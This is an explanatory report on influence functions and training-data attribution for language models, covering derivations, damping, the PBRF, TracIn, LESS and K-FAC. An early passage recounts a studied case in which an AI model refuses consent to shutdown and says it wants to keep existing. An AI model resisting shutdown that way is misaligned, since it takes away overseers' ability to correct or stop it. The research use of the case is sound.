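# Influence functions for language models: pairwise and pointwise scores, and what they cost

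## What influence functions estimate, and the two kinds of score

Influence functions estimate how a trained model's behaviour would change if one of its training examples had been given more weight, given less weight, or left out. They belong to training-data attribution, the branch of machine learning that works out how much each training example contributed to a model's output. The idea comes from statistics, where it was used to find data points that skewed an estimate. Researchers now apply attribution to large language models, and *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists dataset curation, interpretability and data valuation among the uses.

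People often use influence functions to ask which training examples made a model produce a particular output. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) asked this about a dialogue in which a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says it wants to continue existing. Among the training passages they searched for a model with 52 billion parameters, the highest-scoring one came from a science-fiction story in which a computer called Hal pleads with a human crew to stay. Taken as a claim about causes, this means that the model would have given the refusal a somewhat lower probability without that passage in its training text.

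### Retraining without one example

The direct way to check such a claim is to remove the passage from the training data, retrain the model and compare it with the original. This is called leave-one-out retraining.

A language model is a function that assigns probabilities to the next word or piece of a word, using a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The *loss* on an example measures how badly the model predicted it, and is low when the model gave the actual text a high probability. A *forward pass* runs the model once on an example to get its output and loss. A *backward pass* then works back through the computation to get the *gradient*, which lists how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Training repeats both passes over many examples, adjusting the parameters in small steps that lower the loss. Developers train the model first on a very large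 body of general text (*pretraining*) and then on a smaller, more specific set, such as instructions with good answers (*fine-tuning*). Attribution can concern either stage. In the shutdown case, a fine-tuned assistant wrote the reply, but Grosse and colleagues computed the influences on pretrained models.

The *query* is the output or example whose behaviour one wants to explain, here the refusal. Let θ stand for the parameters after training on all the data, and θ₋z for the parameters after training on everything except the example z. The leave-one-out effect of z on a query q is then

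$$L(q;\theta_{-z}) - L(q;\theta),$$

where L is the loss. A positive value means that the loss on the query goes up when z is missing, so z had been helping.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that getting this number for every example in a training set of n requires training n + 1 models. Even a small fine-tuning set of 15,000 examples would take 15,001 runs. Anyone who kept all those models could answer later queries with forward passes alone, but would have to store 15,001 sets of parameters. The method is infeasible for pretraining, where even a single run is too expensive for most organisations.

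Leave-one-out retraining is also noisy. Two runs on identical data give somewhat different models because the starting parameters and the order of the examples vary, and this variation can easily exceed the effect of removing one example. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the error slowly. Hammoudeh and Lowd estimate that halving it takes about four times as many models. So leave-one-out retraining serves mostly as the reference that methods needing less compute approximate.

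### From Hampel's curve to neural networks

Influence functions are older than deep learning. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator, such as a mean or a median, as a function of the whole distribution of the data and studied what is essentially its first derivative. The resulting curve shows how fast the estimate changes as each possible data value gains a little weight. The curve is a straight line for the mean, so a single outlier can move the mean arbitrarily far, but it levels off for the median. In 1977 the statistician R. Dennis Cook proposed Cook's distance, a single number that measures how far a linear regression's fitted values move when one observation is removed. In linear regression, this effect can be calculated exactly from the original fit, without refitting. Neural networks have no such exact rule. Koh and Liang (2017),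 in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the derivative approach to them by showing how to approximate the effect from gradients and products with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, without ever writing that matrix out. Grosse and colleagues reported in 2023 that the largest model anyone else had applied the technique to was an image model with 300 million parameters. They applied it to language models with up to 52 billion.

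Cook's distance gives one number for each data point, while Koh and Liang's score gives one for each pair of a training point and a test point. Researchers have since built both kinds of score for language models.

### The influence matrix

Suppose there are M candidate training examples and N queries. People who want to choose training data, rather than explain a single output, usually replace the queries with a *target set* of examples that represent what the model should become good at, such as a few hundred solved mathematics problems. The scores form a table with M rows and N columns, called the *influence matrix*. Each entry is a *pairwise score*, a number for one training example and one query or target example. A *pointwise score* is a number for one training example alone.

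A small matrix with invented numbers shows how pairwise and pointwise scores relate. A positive entry means the training example lowers the loss on the target.

| Training example | Target 1: arithmetic | Target 2: translation | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| B | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| C | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

Averaging each row of pairwise scores gives one number per training example. People who select data often need a single number because they must either keep or drop each example. But the average hides differences between tasks. A and B get the same average, although A helps a good deal with arithmetic and harms translation while B has little effect on either. C ranks first even for a user who cares only about arithmetic.

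For influence functions proper, the row average estimates a training example's influence on the average loss over the target set. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) notes that the quantity of interest can be the loss on one held-out example or the average loss over a validation set. Since the estimate is linear in that quantity, the score for the average loss equals the average of the separate scores. One can therefore compute the last column directly without filling in the others, though it still depends on the choice of target set. A pointwise method in the narrower sense uses no separate target and computes a score from the training example and perhaps the model's reaction to it. One such score is self-influence, the influence of a training example on the model's loss on that same example, which serves as its own query.

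*Neural Networks for Learnable and Scalable Influence Estimation of Instruction Fine-Tuning Data* (Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür, 2025), presented at NeurIPS, divides methods for choosing fine-tuning data into pairwise and pointwise. Its matrix has 15,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 75 million entries. In their slides for the paper, Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür say that pairwise methods use the information two datasets have in common, for instance to find which items in a general instruction set resemble a set of school mathematics problems, while pointwise methods produce a ranking of importance. They count DELIFT, its variant DELIFT (SE), and LESS as pairwise, and SelectIT as pointwise. They say that pointwise methods need less computation but select worse data, because a pairwise score captures finer effects of an example on what the model learns.

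This report tests both halves of that verdict, which is plausible but has little support in the paper. Only one method represents the pointwise class, each selection result comes from a single run, and Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür say their evaluation focused on whether a small network could reproduce the scores, not on comparing the methods. (Agarwal is also the first author of DELIFT, which performed best.) The pairwise methods also use the target set and SelectIT does not, so a difference in results may come mostly from that extra information rather than from whether the scores form a matrix or a list. The methods also differ in what they measure, and the terminology obscures this difference.

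### Two senses of "influence function"

Strictly, an influence function is a derivative. Koh and Liang add a small extra weight ε to the loss of one training example, assume that retraining finds the best parameters under the new weighting, and calculate how fast the loss on the query changes with ε at ε = 0. Removing one example out of n is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so multiplying the derivative by −1/n estimates the leave-one-out effect. The calculation uses the Hessian and the gradients for the training example and the query, all taken at the model's current parameters, so it doesn't require retraining.

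Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür use the term more loosely. For them influence functions "estimate the value of data", which covers any rule that gives data points a score, and leave-one-out retraining becomes the "brute force" member of the class. Their slides treat "influence function" and "data valuation" as alternatives for the same thing. Two of their four methods show how far this stretches:

- DELIFT places a training example in the model's prompt, as a worked example, and measures how much the model's answer to a target example changes for the better. The parameters stay as they are.
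- SelectIT ranks training examples by the model's own uncertainty about them, which it reads from the probabilities of the next token and combines over several prompts and several sizes of model.

Neither rule takes a derivative with respect to an example's weight or estimates what a different training run would have produced, so they are influence functions only in the loose sense. The same is true of DELIFT (SE), which compares embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) and need not use the model being trained. LESS falls somewhere between the loose and strict senses. Like the strict formula, it uses the gradients of a training example and a target example, but the score, as Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür give it, is the cosine similarity of those gradients, with no Hessian.

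Others use the term "influence functions" in its strict sense. Hammoudeh and Lowd treat influence functions as one of seven main methods for estimating influence. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) lists them as one of four families, which also include methods that treat training examples as players in a cooperative game and methods that follow the model through its training.

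The two kinds of score need different tests. A strict influence score predicts a quantity that we can measure by retraining, so we can check its error. A SelectIT score makes no such prediction, so the only way to judge it is to train a model on the data it picks and see how well the model does. A good result for SelectIT would therefore be little evidence about influence functions in Koh and Liang's sense, and it would not count against SelectIT if those influence functions failed to match retraining.

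### Two senses of "pairwise"

"Pairwise" is also ambiguous. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür write that pairwise functions compute the influence between every pair of points in a dataset, which sounds like training examples against one another, but the matrix they compute sets a fine-tuning set against a target set. Hammoudeh and Lowd use "pointwise influence" for the same kind of number, one training example's effect on one test example. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, also use "pointwise" for the scores of single training examples at a given query, and reserve "pairwise" for interactions between training examples. In what follows, "pairwise" always means a training example against a query or target example, and "interaction" means an interaction between training examples.

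Training examples can interact, so the sum of their individual scores can misstate their joint effect. If two examples are nearly identical, adding both to the data has roughly the same effect as adding one, yet each has a high score by itself, so the sum counts the same benefit twice. For deletion, the sum is too small, because removing either copy has little effect while the other remains. Heo and colleagues correct for this by extending the approximation of the target's loss to second order, which adds a term for every pair of training examples in a group. The term is positive when the two examples shift the parameters in ways that affect the target similarly, and negative when the shifts work against each other. For logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, they derive the term exactly and find that two similar examples are redundant if they have the same label and complementary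 if their labels differ.

The influence matrix has no entry for the interaction between two training examples. Recording the interaction for every pair would require an additional M-by-M table for each target. Selection rules that rank the rows of the matrix and keep the top k, as LESS does, ignore these interactions. Because the highest-scoring examples tend to resemble one another, such rules can fill the selection with near-copies.

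## Deriving the influence of one training example on one output

A few lines of calculus turn Koh and Liang's definition of influence, the derivative with respect to an example's weight, into a formula.

### From a small weight to a score

Suppose training finds the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over n examples,

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i;\theta).$$

Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(z;θ) instead. The best parameters become a function of ε, written θ(ε), with θ(0) = θ*. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small ε

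$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z;\theta(\epsilon))=0.$$

The left side stays at zero as ε changes, so its derivative with respect to ε is also zero. The first term changes because the parameters move, and its rate of change is the Hessian H of J times the rate of that movement. The second term contributes the gradient of z, plus a piece proportional to ε that disappears at ε = 0. This leaves

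$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z;\theta^*)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z;\theta^*).$$

Here H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix that undoes multiplication by H. To find how the loss on a query q moves, the chain rule multiplies the movement of the parameters by the query's own gradient:

$$\frac{dL(q;\theta(\epsilon))}{d\epsilon}=-\nabla L(q;\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z;\theta^*).$$

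With this sign, which Koh and Liang use, a helpful example has a negative score. Others reverse the sign, among them *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*. In what follows, the influence of z on q is

$$I(z,q)=\nabla L(q;\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z;\theta^*),$$

and a positive value means that training on z lowers the loss on q. With ε = −1/n for removal, the estimate of the leave-one-out effect is I(z,q)/n. Since n is the same for every training example, it has no effect on their ranking.

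### What each factor does

If the model already predicts z almost perfectly, the gradient of z is close to zero, so z has little influence on any query. The gradient of q shows which parameter changes affect the loss on q. If H were the identity matrix, the score would be the dot product of the two gradients, which is positive when a small training step on z also lowers the loss on q.

The inverse Hessian adjusts this dot product for the rest of the training data. In a direction of high curvature, a small movement raises the average training loss quickly, so the optimum barely shifts. A gradient component along a direction with curvature 100 counts a hundredth as much as an equal component along a direction with curvature 1. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points.

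Koh and Liang showed the effect of each factor using a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from handwritten 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt, because pixel values are never negative and so neither is the dot product of any two images. With the inverse Hessian, many of the 7s were harmful. Under the model, they were so different from the test image that they lowered its confidence that the image was a 7. When they left out the factor that depends on the training loss, Koh and Liang overestimated the influence of many images that should have scored close to zero.

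*Steering by Influence* (2026) uses influence scores to weight the data for steering a language model's internal activations. It gives a similar reason for keeping the curvature correction, which is that the correction favours examples that bear on one concept over examples that push the model in directions that broadly disturb its predictions.

### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model is a single number θ, fitted to the data 1, 2 and 6 with the loss ½(θ − x)², half the squared error. The average loss is lowest at the mean of the data, so θ* = 3. Each example's loss has a second derivative of 1, so the Hessian of the average loss is also 1.

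The gradient for the example 6 at the optimum is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing it moves the parameter by (1/3) × 1 × (−3) = −1, from 3 to 2. Refitting to 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The prediction falls short because removing the 6 also lowers the curvature from 1 to 2/3, a change the derivation ignored when it set ε to zero. Using the lower curvature gives the correct shift of −1 / (2/3) = −1.5.

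For the query 2, the gradient is 3 − 2 = 1, so I(6, 2) = 1 × 1 × (−3) = −3, and the predicted change in the query's loss is −3/3 = −1. Since the original loss was 0.5, this implies a new loss of −0.5, which is impossible for a squared error. The true loss after refitting without the 6 is 0.125, a change of −0.375. The formula extends the query's loss along a straight line, but the actual curve flattens as θ approaches 2. The predicted sign is still correct, because the model predicts 2 better without the 6.

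The first-order estimate is also inaccurate for adding a second 6 instead of removing the only one. As Grosse and colleagues note, adding and removing an example have equal and opposite effects in a first-order estimate, so the formula predicts that the mean will rise from 3 to 4. The mean of 1, 2, 6 and 6 is actually 3.75. Adding a 6 therefore shifts the mean by +0.75, compared with a prediction of +1, and removing the 6 shifts it by −1.5, compared with a prediction of −1.

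The formula is far more accurate when the change is small. With 100 copies of each number, the mean is still 3, and removing a single 6 changes it by −0.01003, compared with a predicted −0.0100. For the query 2, the predicted change in loss is −0.0100 and the true change is −0.00998. Removing all hundred 6s produces the same error as in the original dataset, with a predicted mean of 2 and a true mean of 1.5. The formula's accuracy here therefore depends on the share of the total training weight that changes, and a large dataset alone doesn't guarantee it.

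One document among many millions is a tiny share of the training data, but all the text from one publisher may not be. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the error of the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed a larger percentage of a small image classifier's training data. Koh and Liang had already called it an open question how to estimate the effect of a subpopulation, such as all the patients from one hospital.

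### Assumptions that language models break

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that the Hessian there is invertible. All three assumptions hold when estimating the mean of a few numbers, but none can be relied on for a language model.

A large network can usually reach the same training loss with many different parameter settings. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming only that the minimum is unique within a neighbourhood of the trained parameters. The score is therefore local to one trained model. It doesn't account for the fact that retraining from new random parameters can reach a very different solution.

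The Hessian has no inverse if we replace θ in the worked example with the sum of two parameters, a + b. Every pair that adds up to 3 then fits the data equally well. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero, and inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero. Networks with more parameters than their data can determine have many such flat directions. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that the Hessian of its overparameterised network has several eigenvalues (the curvatures along the matrix's principal directions) at or near zero.

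Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, either to save computing time or to avoid overfitting. The gradient of J is then not zero, so the equation that began the derivation is false. Some curvatures may be negative, meaning the loss bends downwards in those directions. Dividing by a negative curvature reverses the sign of that direction's contribution to the score.

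### Damping

The usual fix, called *damping*, is to add a small constant λ to every entry on the Hessian's diagonal. This replaces each curvature c with c + λ before the division. In the model with a + b, the flat direction then has curvature λ, so the inverse exists. The gradient of the 6 has no component along the flat direction, so damping changes the prediction only slightly. With λ = 0.01, removing the 6 is predicted to change a + b by −0.995 instead of −1.

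A small λ cannot rescue a direction whose curvature is strongly negative. Most work on large models therefore also replaces the Hessian with the *Gauss-Newton Hessian* G, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but treats the outputs as if they depended on the parameters in a straight line. For cross-entropy, the loss on which language models train, G never has negative curvature, so G + λI always has an inverse (I without arguments is the identity matrix). The score becomes

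$$I_\lambda(z,q)=\nabla L(q;\theta^s)^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z;\theta^s),$$

where θˢ stands for the parameters at which training actually stopped. Even G is too large to write out for a language model, so practical methods approximate it further.

The scores depend on λ, which Heo and colleagues treat as a hyperparameter, a setting the user has to choose. λ hardly affects directions whose curvature is far above it, while directions whose curvature is far below it are all treated as if their curvature were λ. When λ is very large, the curvature drops out and only the dot product of the gradients remains, up to a constant factor. In the one-parameter example, λ = 1 halves the predicted shift, so the formula gives 2.5 after the 6 is removed, even further from the true 1.5.

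Damping is numerically convenient, but it also changes the derivative. Bae and colleagues show that its effect on the derivative is the same as adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² to the training objective. This penalty keeps the new parameters close to the old ones, and leave-one-out retraining doesn't include it.

### The proximal Bregman response function

If the damped formula doesn't approximate leave-one-out retraining, what does it approximate? Bae and colleagues constructed an objective for which it gives the right derivative, and called the solution the *proximal Bregman response function*, or PBRF. In the notation used here, it is

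$$\theta_{\mathrm{PB}}(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)+\epsilon L(z;\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 ,$$

where f(θ, xᵢ) is the model's output on training input xᵢ. Removal again corresponds to ε = −1/n. The middle term then rewards a higher loss on z, and the last term is the penalty that comes from damping. The ordinary training loss has disappeared, and in its place stands the *Bregman divergence*

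$$D_i(y,y^s)=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(y^s)-\nabla \ell_i(y^s)^{\top}(y-y^s),$$

in which ℓᵢ is the loss on example i as a function of the output. It measures how far the loss at the new output y lies above the straight line that touches the loss curve at the old output yˢ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, points out that the divergence and the penalty are never negative and that both vanish at θˢ. This requires a loss that is convex in the outputs, which cross-entropy is. So θˢ is the optimum of the new objective at ε = 0 by construction, however early training stopped.

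The PBRF gives the parameters that would result from pushing the finished model to do worse on z, while keeping its parameters and its predictions on the training data close to what they were. For squared error and cross-entropy, minimizing the divergence amounts to training on the model's own earlier predictions in place of the original labels. Because the divergence has zero slope at the old outputs, its curvature there is exactly G. *Steering by Influence* therefore calls the damped formula the exact influence for the PBRF, though it is only an approximation for the ordinary training objective. "Exact" refers to the derivative at ε = 0, so calculating the effect of fully removing z still involves a straight-line estimate.

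The one-parameter model shows how much the quantities can differ. The table gives θ after removing the 6, first with training completed at θ = 3, then with damping, then with training stopped early at θ = 4. Here λ can safely be set to zero because the curvature is 1.

| Trained value and damping | Formula | PBRF | Retraining to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| θˢ = 3, λ = 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
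| θˢ = 3, λ = 1 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 1.50 |
| θˢ = 4, λ = 0 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 1.50 |

In the last row, retraining moves the parameter by −2.5. Further training on the full data would have moved it from 4 to 3 anyway, so only the remaining −1.5 is due to the 6. The PBRF leaves out the −1 that comes from longer training.

Bae and colleagues split the gap between practical influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three of them are differences between the PBRF and retraining:

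- retraining starts from the original initial parameters rather than the trained ones;
- damping holds the parameters in place;
- retraining continues to improve the fit to all the other data.

The remaining two parts are errors in computing the PBRF, which come from the straight-line approximation and from computing the inverse inexactly. In the neural networks tested, the first three parts made up most of the error, and in a two-layer language model the largest part came from unfinished training. For one small image network, the influence estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the PBRF and −0.55 with the results of retraining from scratch.

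A sceptic could object that this defends the method by changing its target. Close agreement with the PBRF shows that the computation works, but not that the PBRF is what anyone wanted to know. Bae and colleagues reply that many uses never needed exact retraining effects. Someone looking for mislabelled examples wants to know which ones the model's current predictions depend on, and the effect of longer training would obscure this. The PBRF also takes less compute to check, because one can start from the trained model and optimise the new objective directly.

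That defence is convincing for questions about the finished model but weaker for questions about its history. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss nonlinear events in training, such as when complex circuits form or the model's representations are rearranged globally. A passage that set off such a change early in training could have a PBRF near zero if the finished model no longer depends on it. They tested their estimates against the PBRF but left open how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena of interest. Their result for the science-fiction passage about Hal therefore supports a narrower claim than the one about retraining, namely that the finished model would give the refusal a slightly lower probability if it had to fit that passage slightly less well, with its other predictions held nearly fixed.

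### Choosing what to measure

The derivation works for any quantity φ(θ) that changes smoothly with the parameters, not only a loss. We only need to replace the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of φ. The choice of φ determines which behaviour the score explains.

The most common measure of the output is the loss on a whole completion, the text that follows a prompt. This loss is the sum of the losses on the individual tokens (words or pieces of words), so with the parameters and damping held fixed, the completion's influence score is the sum of its tokens' scores. In "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", most tokens reflect grammar and topic, and training examples that help predict those tokens can outrank examples that contain the fact. Measuring the loss on "Warsaw" alone removes the other tokens from the score. A long refusal may have no single token that expresses the refusal,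 so the whole completion is the natural choice, although the score then covers only that wording.

The training side splits in the same way. Kreer and colleagues compute influences between every token of a training sequence and every token of a query, using a method that avoids the Hessian, and the gradient formula allows the same division. A training token's score describes the effect of changing the weight of its loss, not of deleting the token from the text, which would also remove it as context for later tokens.

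A third option is the difference between two completions. Sindlinger and colleagues use pairs of sentences that differ in one property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and subtract the influence on the wrong sentence from the influence on the right one:

$$\Delta I(z)=I(z,q^{+})-I(z,q^{-}).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training sentence about an injured boy scores +0.50 on the right sentence and +0.48 on the wrong one. It helps with the subject matter of both, so the difference is only +0.02. A training sentence in which a man blames himself has the relevant grammar and might score +0.20 and −0.10, for a difference of +0.30. Ranking by the difference, rather than by the score on the right sentence alone, moves the sentence about the man above the one about the boy.

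For the strict formula, this difference is the influence on the gap between the two losses, because the score is linear in the measured quantity. Sindlinger and colleagues first scale each gradient to the same length so that training examples with very large gradients don't dominate. Their contrast is therefore a difference between two cosine similarities and no longer estimates a change in loss. It still addresses a weakness of the plain loss. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a finding by Kowal and colleagues (2026) that loss-based influence tends to turn up examples tied to generic concepts in the query, while a measured quantity built around the concept of interest recovers the intended trait more directly.

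## Pairwise scores from gradients

Write g_z for the gradient of the loss on a training example z, and g_q for the gradient of the loss on a query q, both taken at the trained parameters. The damped formula is then

$$I_\lambda(z,q)=g_q^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_z.$$

The training gradient and the query gradient can be computed independently of each other, and the matrix between them is the same for every pair. Each gradient can therefore be reused for every pair it belongs to. A gradient method needs only 20,000 gradients to fill Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür's matrix of 75 million entries, one for each row and each column.

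There are two convenient ways to group the multiplication. Grosse and colleagues apply the inverse matrix to each query gradient first, since there are usually few queries, and then take one dot product per training example. Alternatively, one can split the inverse into two equal factors and give one to each side, so that every gradient becomes

$$\tilde g=(G+\lambda I)^{-1/2}g$$

and the score is the plain dot product of two such vectors. Finding influential examples then amounts to searching a database for the vectors that best match the query's, a problem for which fast software already exists, as Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, point out.

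Pairwise scores are hard to compute because the gradients and G are so large. A gradient has one entry for each parameter, so for a model with 8 billion parameters, a single gradient takes 32 GB at four bytes per entry, and G has 8 billion rows and columns. The methods differ mainly in how much of G they keep and how much they shorten the gradients.

### TracIn

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, drops the matrix and follows the training run instead. Suppose training takes a plain gradient step on z, with a learning rate η that sets the size of the step. The parameters move by −ηg_z, so to first order the loss on q falls by η times the dot product of g_q and g_z. Adding up the steps that trained on z gives, in the form Sindlinger and colleagues use,

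$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\eta_t\,\nabla L(q;\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla L(z;\theta_t),$$

where z_t is the training example at step t and θ_t stands for the parameters at that moment. Nobody keeps the parameters from every step of a large run, so in practice the sum covers a few saved checkpoints. Some methods use only the last one.

This sum can disagree with the influence formula even about the sign. Suppose the one-parameter model is trained on the data 1, 2 and 6, starting at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient is −6 for the 6 and −2 for the query 2, so TracIn credits a first step on the 6 with 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. The query's loss actually falls by 1.02, from 2 to 0.98. If training returns to the 6 when θ has reached 3, the gradients are −3 and 1 and the credit is −0.3. The total of +0.9 makes the 6 look helpful, although the fully trained model would predict the 2 better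 without it. At the start, any of the three examples would have pushed θ in the right direction, so TracIn credits the 6 with progress that the other two would have made anyway.

The last checkpoint alone gives the right sign here, but examples the model learned from early may have almost no gradient left by then. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) suspect this happens with very common facts, such as that Munich is in Germany.

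### LESS

LESS, which Xia and colleagues published in 2024 as a way to choose fine-tuning data, adapts TracIn to language-model fine-tuning. It begins with a short LoRA warm-up run on a small random sample of the candidate data. LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains a pair of much smaller matrices alongside each large one. Only the small matrices need gradients, so the gradient vectors are far shorter. Most candidates are not used in the warm-up, and their scores predict what a training step on them would do.

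TracIn assumes plain gradient steps, but language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every parameter: m for its gradient and v for its squared gradient. LESS replaces each training gradient with the step Adam would take on that example. In the notation of Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, slightly simplified, this is

$$\Gamma_z=\frac{\hat m_z}{\sqrt{\hat v_z}+\epsilon},\qquad m_z=\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)g_z,\qquad v_z=\beta_2 v+(1-\beta_2)g_z^2.$$

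The β's set how slowly the averages change, and the hats mark a correction for averages that started at zero. Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division reduces the weight of parameters whose gradients are usually large.

LESS then shortens both vectors by a random projection P, which means multiplying them by a random matrix with few rows. Dot products survive this approximately. The score is the cosine similarity of the results (their dot product divided by both their lengths), summed over the warm-up checkpoints with the learning rates as weights:

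$$\mathrm{LESS}(z,q)=\sum_t \eta_t\cos\big(P\,\Gamma_{z,t},\;P\,g_{q,t}\big).$$

The formula contains no Hessian, but Adam's division adds a little curvature information. Chang and colleagues note that dividing gradients by √v is equivalent to keeping only the diagonal of a Gauss-Newton approximation. This equivalence holds only if both gradients in the product are divided. LESS divides only the training gradient, so each component of the product is divided by √v, whereas the diagonal approximation would divide it by v.

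### Large gradients and cosine similarity

For a fixed query, a raw dot product ranks training examples by the length of their gradient times the cosine of its angle to the query's gradient, so a long gradient can make up for a poor match. Text that the model predicts badly has long gradients, and so do long passages, because the loss on a passage is a sum over its tokens. Suppose a rambling web page has a gradient of length 50 and a cosine of 0.05, while a relevant sentence has a gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.9. The web page scores 2.5 and ranks above the sentence, which scores 1.8.

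Chang and colleagues measured how much this matters with an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on C4, a corpus of 365 million passages of web text. The queries were facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. Dot products, even after division by the optimiser's √v, often retrieved long and irrelevant passages. A passage supporting the fact appeared in the top ten for only 1.5% of queries with dot products, compared with 39.3% with cosine similarity. In a test they call *tail-patching*, Chang and colleagues also trained the finished model for a single step on each retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. The average rise was 0.04% for dot products and 1.95% for cosine similarity.

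The tail-patch result is surprising because dividing by gradient length penalises the examples that change the model most, so one would expect the retrieved passages to become more relevant but less influential. Chang and colleagues conclude that the division removes noise, and that the long gradients did not have much effect on the query.

Cosine similarity also has a meaning in terms of influence. If each gradient already carries its half of the inverse matrix, the squared length of the training vector is I(z,z), the example's self-influence. The cosine is therefore

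$$\cos(\tilde g_z,\tilde g_q)=\frac{I_\lambda(z,q)}{\sqrt{I_\lambda(z,z)\,I_\lambda(q,q)}}.$$

Ranking by it favours examples that change the query a great deal for the amount they change the model's loss overall.

Normalising the gradients can be reasonable, but the score then no longer estimates the effect of leaving an example out. An example that the model already fits well should have almost no influence, yet after normalisation it counts as much as any other. Koh and Liang demonstrated the same error on handwritten digits.

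Normalisation also replaces a bias towards long texts with one towards fragments. In a model that Sindlinger and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, 22% of the sentences ranked in the top ten for factual queries were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to unit normalisation, because a single mention of a name makes up much of a short text's gradient.

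Using cosines also changes the row averages of the influence matrix. An average of cosines weights every target example equally, whereas the influence on the average loss gives more weight to targets with large gradients. One can still compute the average in one step, but only by normalising the target gradients before averaging them.

### K-FAC: two small matrices for one large one

Using more than the diagonal of G requires a way to apply its inverse without writing the matrix out. Earlier work did this with iterative solvers such as LiSSA, which starts from the query gradient and repeatedly corrects it using estimates of G from small batches of data. Each iteration takes at least as much compute as a gradient, and accurate results often require thousands of iterations per query. Grosse and colleagues instead fitted a compact substitute for G once per model and used it for all queries.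 The substitute builds on Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC).

One layer of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, turns 768 inputs into 3,072 outputs. Excluding bias terms, the layer has 768 × 3,072 = 2,359,296 weights. Its block of G has that many rows and columns, so it has about 5.6 trillion entries, which take up 22 terabytes.

K-FAC first treats the layers as unrelated, which discards all entries of G that link a weight in one layer to a weight in another. It then exploits the form of a layer's gradient. For a single token, the derivative for a weight is the input that the weight multiplies, times the derivative of the loss with respect to the output that the weight feeds. If a is the vector of 768 inputs and s the vector of 3,072 output derivatives, the layer's gradient consists of all products of an entry of a with an entry of s. This is the Kronecker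 product a ⊗ s. (For matrices, the Kronecker product replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole of the second.) The layer's block of G is an average over tokens, written E, and K-FAC splits it in two:

$$G_\ell=\mathbb{E}\big[aa^{\top}\otimes ss^{\top}\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}\big[aa^{\top}\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[ss^{\top}\big]=A\otimes S.$$

A is a 768 × 768 matrix and S is 3,072 × 3,072. Together they hold about 10 million entries, or 40 megabytes. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so A and S can be inverted separately, whereas their product is too large to invert directly. Applying this inverse to a gradient means arranging the gradient as a matrix V with 3,072 rows and 768 columns and computing S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

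The derivatives in S come from tokens sampled from the model instead of those in the training text. For cross-entropy, the average over sampled tokens equals G. Using the training tokens gives a different matrix, the *empirical Fisher*, whose properties Grosse and colleagues describe as less favourable.

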